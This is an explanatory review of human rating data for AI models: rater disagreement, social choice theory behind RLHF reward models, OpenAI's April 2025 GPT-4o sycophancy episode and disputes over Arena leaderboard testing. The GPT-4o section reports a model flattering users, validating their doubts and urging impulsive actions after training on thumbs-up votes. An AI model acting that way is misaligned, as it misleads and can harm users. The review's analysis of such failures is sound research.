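Studies of other rating data disagree about how much a rater's background matters. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers posts about US elections, the strongest link was between raters' political ideology and whether they labelled a post as speculation, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). For hate speech, the link with ideology was 0.17. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites some researchers who traced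 much of the disagreement among raters to demographics and others who found that demographics explained only a limited part of it.

The method of analysis accounts for some of this conflict. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) re-examined four datasets of offensive or hateful online comments. In one of them, 262 people gave about 50 judgements each. If a few of the older raters are strict, an analysis that treats all their judgements as independent will make older people in general look strict. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* reports a notable effect of age and occupation in this dataset. Maurer and colleagues allowed for differences between individual raters and found no clear effect of any trait by itself.

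Some differences between groups of raters depended on the comment. Hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores, and in another dataset women seemed to give higher scores to comments with slurs about prostitution. A developer could use such results to decide which items need more raters from a particular group.

Maurer and colleagues also split one large international pool of raters into two halves with similar backgrounds. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both halves. Two panels that match the population equally well in background may therefore still judge differently.

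### Whose opinions models reflect

Rating surveys show what people want from a model. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) instead studied how closely models' own answers match people's opinions. The researchers put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They then compared the probability each model gave to each option with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups.

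Their measure takes account of the order of the options. Moving a person's answer from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" costs 1 step, and moving it to "not at all" costs 3. If W is the smallest average number of steps that turns one set of answers into the other, and N is the number of options, then

alignment on a question = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Suppose the public splits evenly over four options and a model always picks the first. The average distance between the model's answer and the public's is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5 steps, so the alignment is 1 − 1.5/3, or 0.5. A model can therefore score badly just by always giving the same answer to a question that divides the public.

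On most topics, the models matched the American public about as closely as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Models trained with human feedback tended to match the public less closely. The table compares OpenAI's original davinci with text-davinci-003, a later version trained with feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
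| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

In this study, feedback reduced the models' alignment with liberals as well as with other groups, but it still moved them to the left in relative terms, and people often cite the study as evidence of that shift. Alignment fell partly because text-davinci-003 usually put most of its probability on a single answer. It gave more than 99% to approving of Joe Biden, and no large group of Americans is that unanimous. All the models represented people over 65, Mormons and widowed people poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped only modestly.

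These models date from 2022 or earlier. The Community Alignment survey, the nearest later check, used ordinary requests instead of poll questions and found similarly narrow answers from 21 newer models. Neither study separates the raters' influence from that of the training text and the developers' instructions, which also shape the models' answers.

### Whose judgement should count

How to treat disagreement between raters depends first on whether the question is about facts or values. The dose at which a drug becomes toxic is a matter of fact, so a pharmacologist's answer should outweigh any number of votes. How bluntly a chatbot should warn a user about that dose is partly a matter of values. PRISM's participants largely agreed that factual accuracy mattered, with average scores of at least 86 out of 100. Their scores for whether a model should reflect their own values averaged 54 and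 varied widely.

Rating tasks often mix questions of fact with questions of value. In DICES, a false claim and a political endorsement are both rated "unsafe", although a fact-checker could settle only the claim. Developers would do better to ask about accuracy separately and send those questions to people who know the subject.

For questions of value, there is an obvious case for asking a representative sample of the public, because models affect everyone and nobody is an expert on what everyone should want. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tested this by letting different samples choose a model for the whole population. When only American men chose, the population was usually less satisfied than when a representative sample did. But a minority can be worse off even when the average is good. A panel of 100 White Americans tended to choose models that the population rated slightly higher on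 average, but non-White participants were worse off.

This is a reason to give more weight to the people affected, who bear the harm and may recognise an insult or a threat that others miss, as in the lynching example. But it is hard to decide who speaks for them. Seven of the 23 Black raters did not call that reply unsafe, so a developer who recruits only one or two members of a group may mistake an unusual view for the group's.

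*Domain experts* can notice dangers that lay raters overlook. Google's safety specialists labelled every conversation in the smaller DICES set and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The specialists said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Some of that 30% will be real hazards that the crowd missed. But the specialists also write the guidelines for such ratings, so in other cases they may have been applying company policy more strictly. Their training gives them no special authority over whether that policy is right.

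A developer's written rules at least let outsiders see and criticise the standard. They also make ratings more consistent, as DeepMind found when it asked Sparrow's raters about specific rules. But raters can consistently apply a bad rule, and the company that writes the rules also profits from the model. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) criticises the widely used standard that models be "helpful, honest, and harmless". It quotes the developers as saying they chose these words partly because they are "simple and memorable", which is a weak basis for deciding what counts as harm.

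Letting *each user* decide for their own case avoids imposing one answer on people who want different things. This works well for tone or length but badly when the output is about someone else, since a user who enjoys a racist joke is not the person it harms. Users may also rate highly what is bad for them. In *PRISM-X*, both versions trained on ratings became more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend, and participants gave higher scores to conversations with those traits.

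These positions conflict less if each applies only to the questions it suits. Experts can settle facts, users can choose the style they prefer, and affected groups can have more say in how a model speaks about them. Public rules can cover controversies such as abortion, where everyone has a stake and no group has special knowledge. Someone must still decide which kind of question an output raises, and people will sometimes disagree about that.

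### Asking the public for rules

A developer can ask people to propose a standard directly instead of inferring one from their ratings. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023 in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. Anthropic trained one model on the resulting rules and another on rules it had written itself. In this kind of training, a model compares outputs with the written rules, so people do not have to rate each output.

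The model with the public's rules showed less bias across nine social categories on BBQ, the test of stereotyping that DeepMind used on Sparrow. It did about as well as the other model on tests of language and mathematics. This is a better result for social bias than InstructGPT or Sparrow achieved with ratings, but the study compared two sets of rules, so it does not show that rules work better than ratings. A model can also lower its BBQ score by answering "I don't know" more often, so the test does not show that its treatment of people improved everywhere. The organisers left out proposals that divided the participants, so the method finds common ground without resolving the disputes that make values hard to rate.

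In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge answers to contested questions. It compared their choices with its existing Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues write that effective participation requires "being asked and being heard". OpenAI controlled both, since it chose the questions and decided which objections to accept.

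### Replacing local raters with models

Recruiting raters from many places is slow and costly, so developers are tempted to use a model instead. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 comments in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. The models chose among six labels, such as "violence", "propaganda" and "not hateful". The researchers also told each model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a woman, a Hindu or a journalist.

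None of the models met the researchers' demanding standard for a "human-like" annotator. It required a kappa of at least 0.85 on the labelling task, whereas the physicians who graded HealthBench reached only about 0.36 with each other. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three graduate students, so a model could be marked wrong for a judgement that many Bangla speakers would share. The newest models tested date from early 2025, and later ones may do better.

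The models' instability is stronger evidence against them, because it does not depend on the students' labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels differed by 31% depending on whether the prompt described it as a journalist or not a journalist. For Qwen 2.5, a smaller model, the difference between "female" and "not female" was under 1%. Hasan and colleagues treat this consistency as a sign of fairness. Consistency is useful in a single judge, but a model whose answers never change with the identity in the prompt cannot replace a panel whose members judge differently.

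*PRISM-X* tested that use directly. Kirk, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's background and stated values, and had it rank the same four conversations the participant had ranked. It picked the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the simulated users held their own conversations, this fell to 32%, and the simulated users were much more alike than the real participants. Their combined rankings still put the four models in the same order as the participants' rankings did. A developer could therefore use simulated raters to compare models overall, but would lose most of the individual disagreement these surveys were designed to record.

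## Theory of combining ratings from people who disagree

The rating surveys show that people want different things from a model, but ordinary RLHF trains one reward model on all their comparisons. This combines their preferences as a voting rule would, though nobody deliberately chose the rule. Researchers have used social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, to identify this rule and when it gives bad results.

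### Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The most obvious example is who the rater is. Another is the rater's instructions, if a developer mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with ones made for safety.

They proved that when there is hidden context, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. If P(A preferred to X) is the share of raters who prefer A to X, then

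Borda count of A = average of P(A preferred to X) over all the other answers X

The theorem assumes that developers have unlimited comparisons, choose every pair of answers equally often, and use a reward model that can give any answer any score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that an answer that wins more often on average must end up with a higher reward. Training adjusts the rewards until each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, and raising an answer's reward raises its predicted win rate against every opponent.

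### An example with three answers

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each row's answer to each column's.

| Answer | Over A | Over B | Over C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B has the highest sum and therefore the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes gives rewards of about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. Under those rewards, 58% of raters would prefer B to A, but only 40% do. The formula cannot match all three results with one number per answer, and B's unanimous win over C raises its reward above A's.

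If the developer removes C, only A and B remain, and A wins by 60 to 40 without any rater changing their mind about either answer.

B is a defensible winner because every rater ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those backed by a narrow majority. The usual criticism is that the method favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

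### Which answers raters compare

Developers rarely choose pairs uniformly. They usually sample answers from a model, so other answers are compared more often with the ones the model writes often. Halpern and colleagues show that the Borda result still holds if each comparison is weighted by how often the opposing answer appears. In the example, B wins if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, and A wins if C makes up less. Whether the 60% or the 40% get their favourite therefore depends on how often the model writes an answer that almost nobody wants.

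Near-duplicates have the same effect. A language model can write ten versions of C that differ only in phrasing, and each one gives B another easy win. Voting theorists call such copies clones. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) cites a way of reweighting the comparisons that makes reward models robust to clones.

Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A now gets the highest reward, even though the raters and answers are the same. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF also follows pairwise majorities if a single rater labels each pair.

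Under Borda count, an answer that every rater prefers to another always gets the higher reward. Hollender and Kraiczy show that this guarantee can fail when the reward model is limited in form, as all real ones are. They extend an earlier proof for linear reward models, the simplest kind, to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks. Because such a model cannot fit every comparison, training concentrates on answers that differ greatly and can get a small difference wrong even when every rater agrees about it. Principles can take the place of raters in this proof, so a reward model could give a higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic. Hollender and Kraiczy restore the guarantee for linear models by choosing the comparisons carefully, but only in an idealised setting.

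### Strength of preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

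This again happens because comparisons leave out how strong each preference is. If 20% of students would gain 10 units from the information and 80% would lose 1, the average student would gain 1.2 units, but the information would still lose the vote by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons like these, however many there are. Counting strength of preference is also risky, because it can let whoever feels most strongly decide the outcome.

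Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average benefit this can cost. They assume that each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer, and define

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

in the worst case over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users could be getting half of what they might have had.

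Unlike Siththaranjan and colleagues, they assume that people choose with some randomness. Each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry formula, which replaces the gap between two answers' rewards with β times the gap between that user's utilities for them. β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. The randomness helps because users with a weak preference will sometimes vote for the answer they like less. At a β of 5, a user picks the answer they prefer 99.3% of the time if the utility gap is 1, and 62% of the time if it is 0.1.

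But a gap ten times as large moves the vote only about four times as far from an even split. Suppose 20% of users value a special answer at 1 and an ordinary one at 0, and the other 80% value the ordinary answer at 0.1 and the special one at 0. The vote comes out almost exactly even, although average utility is 0.20 for the special answer and 0.08 for the ordinary one. If there are many ordinary answers and each user makes one comparison, no method can pick out the special answer except by luck. Gölz and colleagues prove that every method therefore has a distortion of at least

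(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5.

### RLHF and Nash learning

Gölz and colleagues study an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, that does not assign each answer a single score. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the three-answer example, it always produces A, whether or not C is included, because A beats each of the others.

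Nash learning achieves the minimum distortion given by the formula, so with a β of 5, users would get at least 39% of the best achievable average utility. RLHF can do worse. If training can move the language model any distance from its starting point, the proven guarantee for RLHF is only about 16%, and the true worst case is somewhere between 16% and 39%.

When developers keep the trained model close to the starting one, as they do in practice, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. The proof uses three answers, X, Y and Z. Suppose β is 5, 97% of users value Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, and the other 3% value Y at 1 and the others at 0. Z easily beats both X and Y, but Y wins 3.6% of its comparisons with Z, while X wins 3.2%. If nearly all the comparisons involve Z, the reward model scores Y above X.

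That matters only if the language model cannot learn to write Z. If it almost never wrote Z before RLHF and has to stay close to its original behaviour, RLHF can only shift it between X and Y, and shifts it towards Y, even though X would win 71% of direct comparisons with Y. Average utility is then about 0.03 instead of the 0.19 that X would give.

In a later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the starting model writes. Without a mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. According to the paper, the loss also stays fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers therefore have a practical reason to ask raters to compare the current model's own answers instead of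 reusing an old dataset from a different model.

### How far the proofs apply to real raters

A theorem of this kind can establish that a failure is possible, or that no method can rule it out, but experiments are needed to measure how often the failure occurs with real prompts and real people. Distortion in particular describes the worst possible population, and an actual population may be much easier to satisfy.

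The proofs also depend on assumptions about raters. Gölz and colleagues use the same β for everyone, but a careful rater's choices follow their preferences more closely than a hurried rater's do. They treat one person's utility of 0.5 as equal to another's, although nobody can measure whether the two are equal. They also assume that people's choices reflect fixed utilities, but people's scores in *PRISM-X* often conflicted with their rankings.

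Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference learning ranks answers by average utility if hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind for every answer. Given enough data, raters' random lapses of attention should therefore mostly cancel out, unlike their systematic errors.

Most of this theory judges success by what raters prefer, so it doesn't account for raters who are wrong. If most people prefer a false answer because they believe it, even a perfect voting rule will select it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) cite research suggesting that votes by varied groups can improve accuracy on factual questions, but this works only if people's mistakes differ. They also ask whether developers should correct for raters' known irrationalities, and warn that someone could use such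 corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

### Strategic raters

A rater who cares about the outcome may get a better one by giving a false ranking. In the three-answer example, the 60% who want A can make it win by pretending to like B least. If they all report A, C, B, B's sum falls from 1.4 to 0.8 and A wins with 1.2. A would win even if only slightly more than a third of them lied.

Raters can also exaggerate their scores to influence the combined result. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest score produces an average of 5, but a score of 0 lowers the average to 4, closer to what the rater wants. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 6 whether the rater gives 3 or 0, so the rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

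A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can benefit from misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that two existing methods designed for raters with diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In the paper's example, the rater claims to care strongly about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody.

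But with k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, so with ten raters it can guarantee at most a tenth of that benefit. This follows from a classic theorem about elections, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one fixed rater's preferences or choose between two outcomes fixed in advance. Following one rater can be terrible for everyone else, and the two fixed outcomes may both be useless.

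Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates each rater's preferences separately and then takes the median for each feature of the answers. Raters can still gain a little by lying, but the gain shrinks as each rater supplies more data. The result approaches the best achievable one as raters and data increase. The proof requires that a known list of features captures everything raters care about, and that the model can vary those features independently. The developer must also know which rater made each comparison.

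*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) focuses on a simpler strategyproof method called random dictatorship, which draws one rater at random and follows that person's preferences. Raters gain nothing by lying, because their reports count only if they are drawn, but the outcome ignores everyone else's preferences.

These proofs do not show that raters misreport. Someone paid to compare answers about recipes has little reason to misreport, and one person among thousands usually has little influence. The incentive is stronger on political topics and for organised groups.

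### Remedies and their costs

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a distribution of possible scores for each answer. An answer that everyone finds mediocre should get a narrow distribution, and one that some people love and others hate should get a wide one. They tested this on comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the reward models did not receive this information.

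The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of them. The better of two versions of the new method reduced this to 13.4% when the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its range, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without the low scoring, the same version preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of the jailbreaks, more than the ordinary model.

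The range shows that people disagree, but not who disagrees or who is right. Scoring answers by the bottom of the range gives objectors something close to a veto. This is sensible when an answer explains how to make a weapon, but it would also penalise an accurate answer that a minority resents.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts raters into groups by their choices and fits a separate reward model to each group. It then trains the language model to improve results for whichever group is currently worst off. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different preferences. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time when the groups were the same size, but only 42.0% of the time, worse than guessing, when that group was outnumbered ten to one.

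On one pair of groups, a language model trained with MaxMin beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. Ordinary RLHF scored 55.1% and 45.1% when the first group outnumbered the second ten to one. However, Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained the MaxMin model on groups of equal size, and with equal groups ordinary RLHF rose to 56.0% and 52.0%. The test used only 50 prompts, so small differences between these scores are weak evidence.

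Real groups are also much less uniform than simulated ones. The Black raters in DICES disagreed with each other about the lynching reply, so a method meant to protect a group may protect only its most common view. And because MaxMin ignores a group's size, a few people with unreasonable demands can make the result worse for everyone else. MaxMin is also one of the two methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues showed are not strategyproof.

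Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a jury should rank each set of answers, and that developers should combine the rankings by a rule they have chosen and published before training the reward model. This takes more work because several people must rank every set. The choice of rule can also decide the outcome. In their example with 23 voters and three options, the voting rules Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs each produce a different winner.

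Arrow's theorem, from 1951, shows that no rule for turning any set of individual rankings into a group ranking can respect unanimous preferences, rank A against B using only people's preferences between those two, and also prevent one person from dictating the result. Borda count breaks the second condition, which is why removing C changed the winner.

Developers can change the rule for combining ratings by changing the penalty that training minimises. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed penalties that imitate the Copeland rule and another majority-based rule. They found a trade-off between a rule's guarantees and stable training.

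If half of users want only one answer and half want only another, any single policy gives the average user half of what is possible. A personalised model can satisfy everyone, but the obstacle is getting information about which answer each user wants. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) found that even finding the best single policy for a mixed population requires more information about the raters than their votes.

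*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion guarantee of Nash learning to every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. The method needs only one comparison per user. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The developer must know each person's groups during training and whenever the model is used, which may mean collecting or inferring sensitive information. Small groups get weaker guarantees because the error depends on how many of their members supply comparisons.

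Personalisation suits a choice among four coffees, because one user's choice doesn't affect what anyone else drinks. In *PRISM-X*, adapting a chatbot to each person added little to the gain from pooled ratings. Conitzer and colleagues also write that separate systems can divide people unnecessarily, and that some institutions cannot give different users different systems. A government that adopts one system for all its citizens still has to combine their preferences.

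## Evidence from practice in user votes, public leaderboards and paid rating work

Theories of how to combine ratings mostly take the ratings as given. In practice, ratings come from users who casually press a button, visitors to public websites, and contractors working under time pressure. Evidence from these settings covers far more people than any experiment, and the people and companies involved have real reasons to please, hurry or cheat. But companies change many things at once, so causes are hard to separate, and a reporter who finds a few contractors breaking a rule usually can't tell how many others do.

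### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

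OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also included fresher data and changed how the model uses memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user). Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

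OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small added signal can do this if it favours flattery strongly enough. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the signal from users' votes scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If t is the weight on users' votes and 1 − t the weight on the primary signal, the flattering answer gets the higher total when

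0.4t > 0.1(1 − t)

which is true whenever t is above 0.2. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not give its weights.

OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records what a user thought of an answer at the time. A user whom ChatGPT encourages to quit a job may give a thumbs-up immediately and regret quitting months later, but the vote will still count in favour of the answer.

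The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and said only that each change may have played a part. Neither account compares versions of the same model trained with and without the votes, so neither shows how much the votes contributed.

### Why OpenAI released the update

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests, has experienced staff talk to the model, and then runs an A/B test that compares the reactions of a small number of users with those of people using the existing version. For the new model, the automated tests generally looked good, and the A/B test users seemed to like it.

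Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to check their impression against. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The company gave more weight to its good metrics than to the vague unease of a few testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

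The A/B test was also not fully independent of the model's training. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, choices between two answers, and patterns of use, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up votes. A good result on those votes was therefore likely whether or not the answers had improved. In this process, only the expert testers judged the model by a different standard.

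After the release, OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. User feedback was among the signals it monitored, and a written complaint about flattery gives a developer much more information than a missing thumbs-up, so user feedback probably helped to expose the fault as well as to cause it.

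OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block releases over behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early test phase for interested users and said it would announce even subtle updates, which it had not done this time. In its first account, it said it would revise how it used feedback to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That change addresses the fault most directly, but long-term satisfaction is harder to measure because a company has to wait and then work out which answers were responsible for it.

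### Sycophancy in ratings before and since

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already analysed existing human comparisons of answers and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. All five AI assistants tested showed sycophancy across four kinds of task. OpenAI therefore had reason to expect that a signal based on users' approval would encourage sycophancy.

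*PRISM-X* measured a rise in sycophancy in 2026 by comparing versions of the same Llama model that differed in their training on people's ratings. This comparison is better evidence than the GPT-4o episode that such training increases sycophancy. But the Llama model was much smaller than GPT-4o, and its training did not include the other reward signals that OpenAI uses to counteract flattery.

OpenAI now also pays people to look for sycophancy. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported for the news site 404 Media that hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT prompts. For each prompt, a contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several possible replies. Internal documents Cox saw show that contractors train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as a person. Cox also notes that several lawsuits allege that GPT-4o's sycophancy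 contributed to users' suicides.

Contractors have a clear advantage over users in judging flattery because it isn't aimed at them. But as outsiders, they often find it hard to tell whether praise or reassurance was deserved. They sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which helps them judge but also exposes more of the user's private life. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it filters out personal information first, though it acknowledges that the filter can miss some. Some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation secret.

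### How Arena turns votes into rankings

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is the public website whose votes Wen and colleagues used for their general reward model. Since 2023, visitors have entered their own prompts, received answers from two unnamed models, and voted for one of them or for a tie. Companies advertise their places on the resulting leaderboard.

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would be unfair to those that faced strong opponents. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes. This is the same formula that developers use for reward models, except that each model gets a single strength for all its answers. Arena reports the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess ratings, on which

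P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their contests, leaving ties aside, and a model rated 17 points above another should win 52%. Two models can therefore be several places apart on the leaderboard even when voters choose each almost equally often.

The formula gives reliable scores only if the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance. It also assumes that if model A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C, and that a chain of contests connects every model to every other. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. If visitors start asking different kinds of questions after a model disappears, its score will still reflect the old questions, which makes comparisons with newer models less reliable.

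### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* drew on about two million contests from January 2024 to April 2025. Its most serious finding is that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

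A company that can choose which of several scores to publish can rise in a ranking through luck alone. Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model to Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. If these margins are 95% intervals, identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time, so chance alone could explain the gap.

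The advantage depends on how many versions the company tests and how many votes each receives. With margins like these, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 22 points too high. Four times as many votes would halve that excess. If the published model kept receiving votes after release, most of the excess would eventually disappear.

The advantage lasts longer when the versions really differ, because more votes will not remove the difference. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well on their internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them, although the margins of error overlap slightly. A company that picks the winner gets a model that Arena's visitors prefer, but the preference may not extend to other people or other tasks.

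Arena's operators disputed the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had used a simulation to estimate how much a company gains from private testing, but their paper describes the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators objected that the numbers were unrelated to their site. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation just drew scores from a bell curve, so the result depended entirely on the width the researchers chose. The note reports a separate simulation of 50 identical versions, in which the score differences were negligible.

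The objection to the 100-point figure is sound. The figure depends on an assumed spread and the paper itself states it in two ways, so it should not be quoted. But the operators' simulation uses identical versions, so it measures only the gain from luck. Companies test versions that differ, and the simulation cannot show how much they gain by choosing among those.

The operators also said that they publish only the score of the model a company releases, so that no company can simply report its highest test result. This reply disappointed the software developer Simon Willison, who argued that Arena is encouraging companies to game it if they can test dozens of models, release the one that scores best and keep the other scores secret. Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to a fixed number of private versions, for example three at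 a time. According to The Decoder, the operators said they were considering some of the paper's other proposals, including fairer selection of the models that visitors see.

Testing on Arena also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data from Arena's contests and OpenAI 20.4%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks. Training on Arena data evidently helps a model do well on similar questions, but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate in general.

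The two sides also disagreed about how much data had gone to open models, which anyone can download. The operators complained that the paper put the share at 8.8% when it was really 40.9%. Much of the gap arises because they defined "open" differently. The paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. It gives a separate figure of 29.7% for models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose licences are more restrictive. Together, the two figures come to nearly 39%.

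Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, an AI company, and began investigating because Arena seemed to be showing their model less often than its rivals. Arena's operators were defending a site whose value depends on trust in its rankings. The experiment with the two identical copies is still persuasive, because its result does not depend on anyone's account of Arena's policies.

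### Llama 4

A model's ranking can depend heavily on which version is tested. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, shortly before *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced, cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

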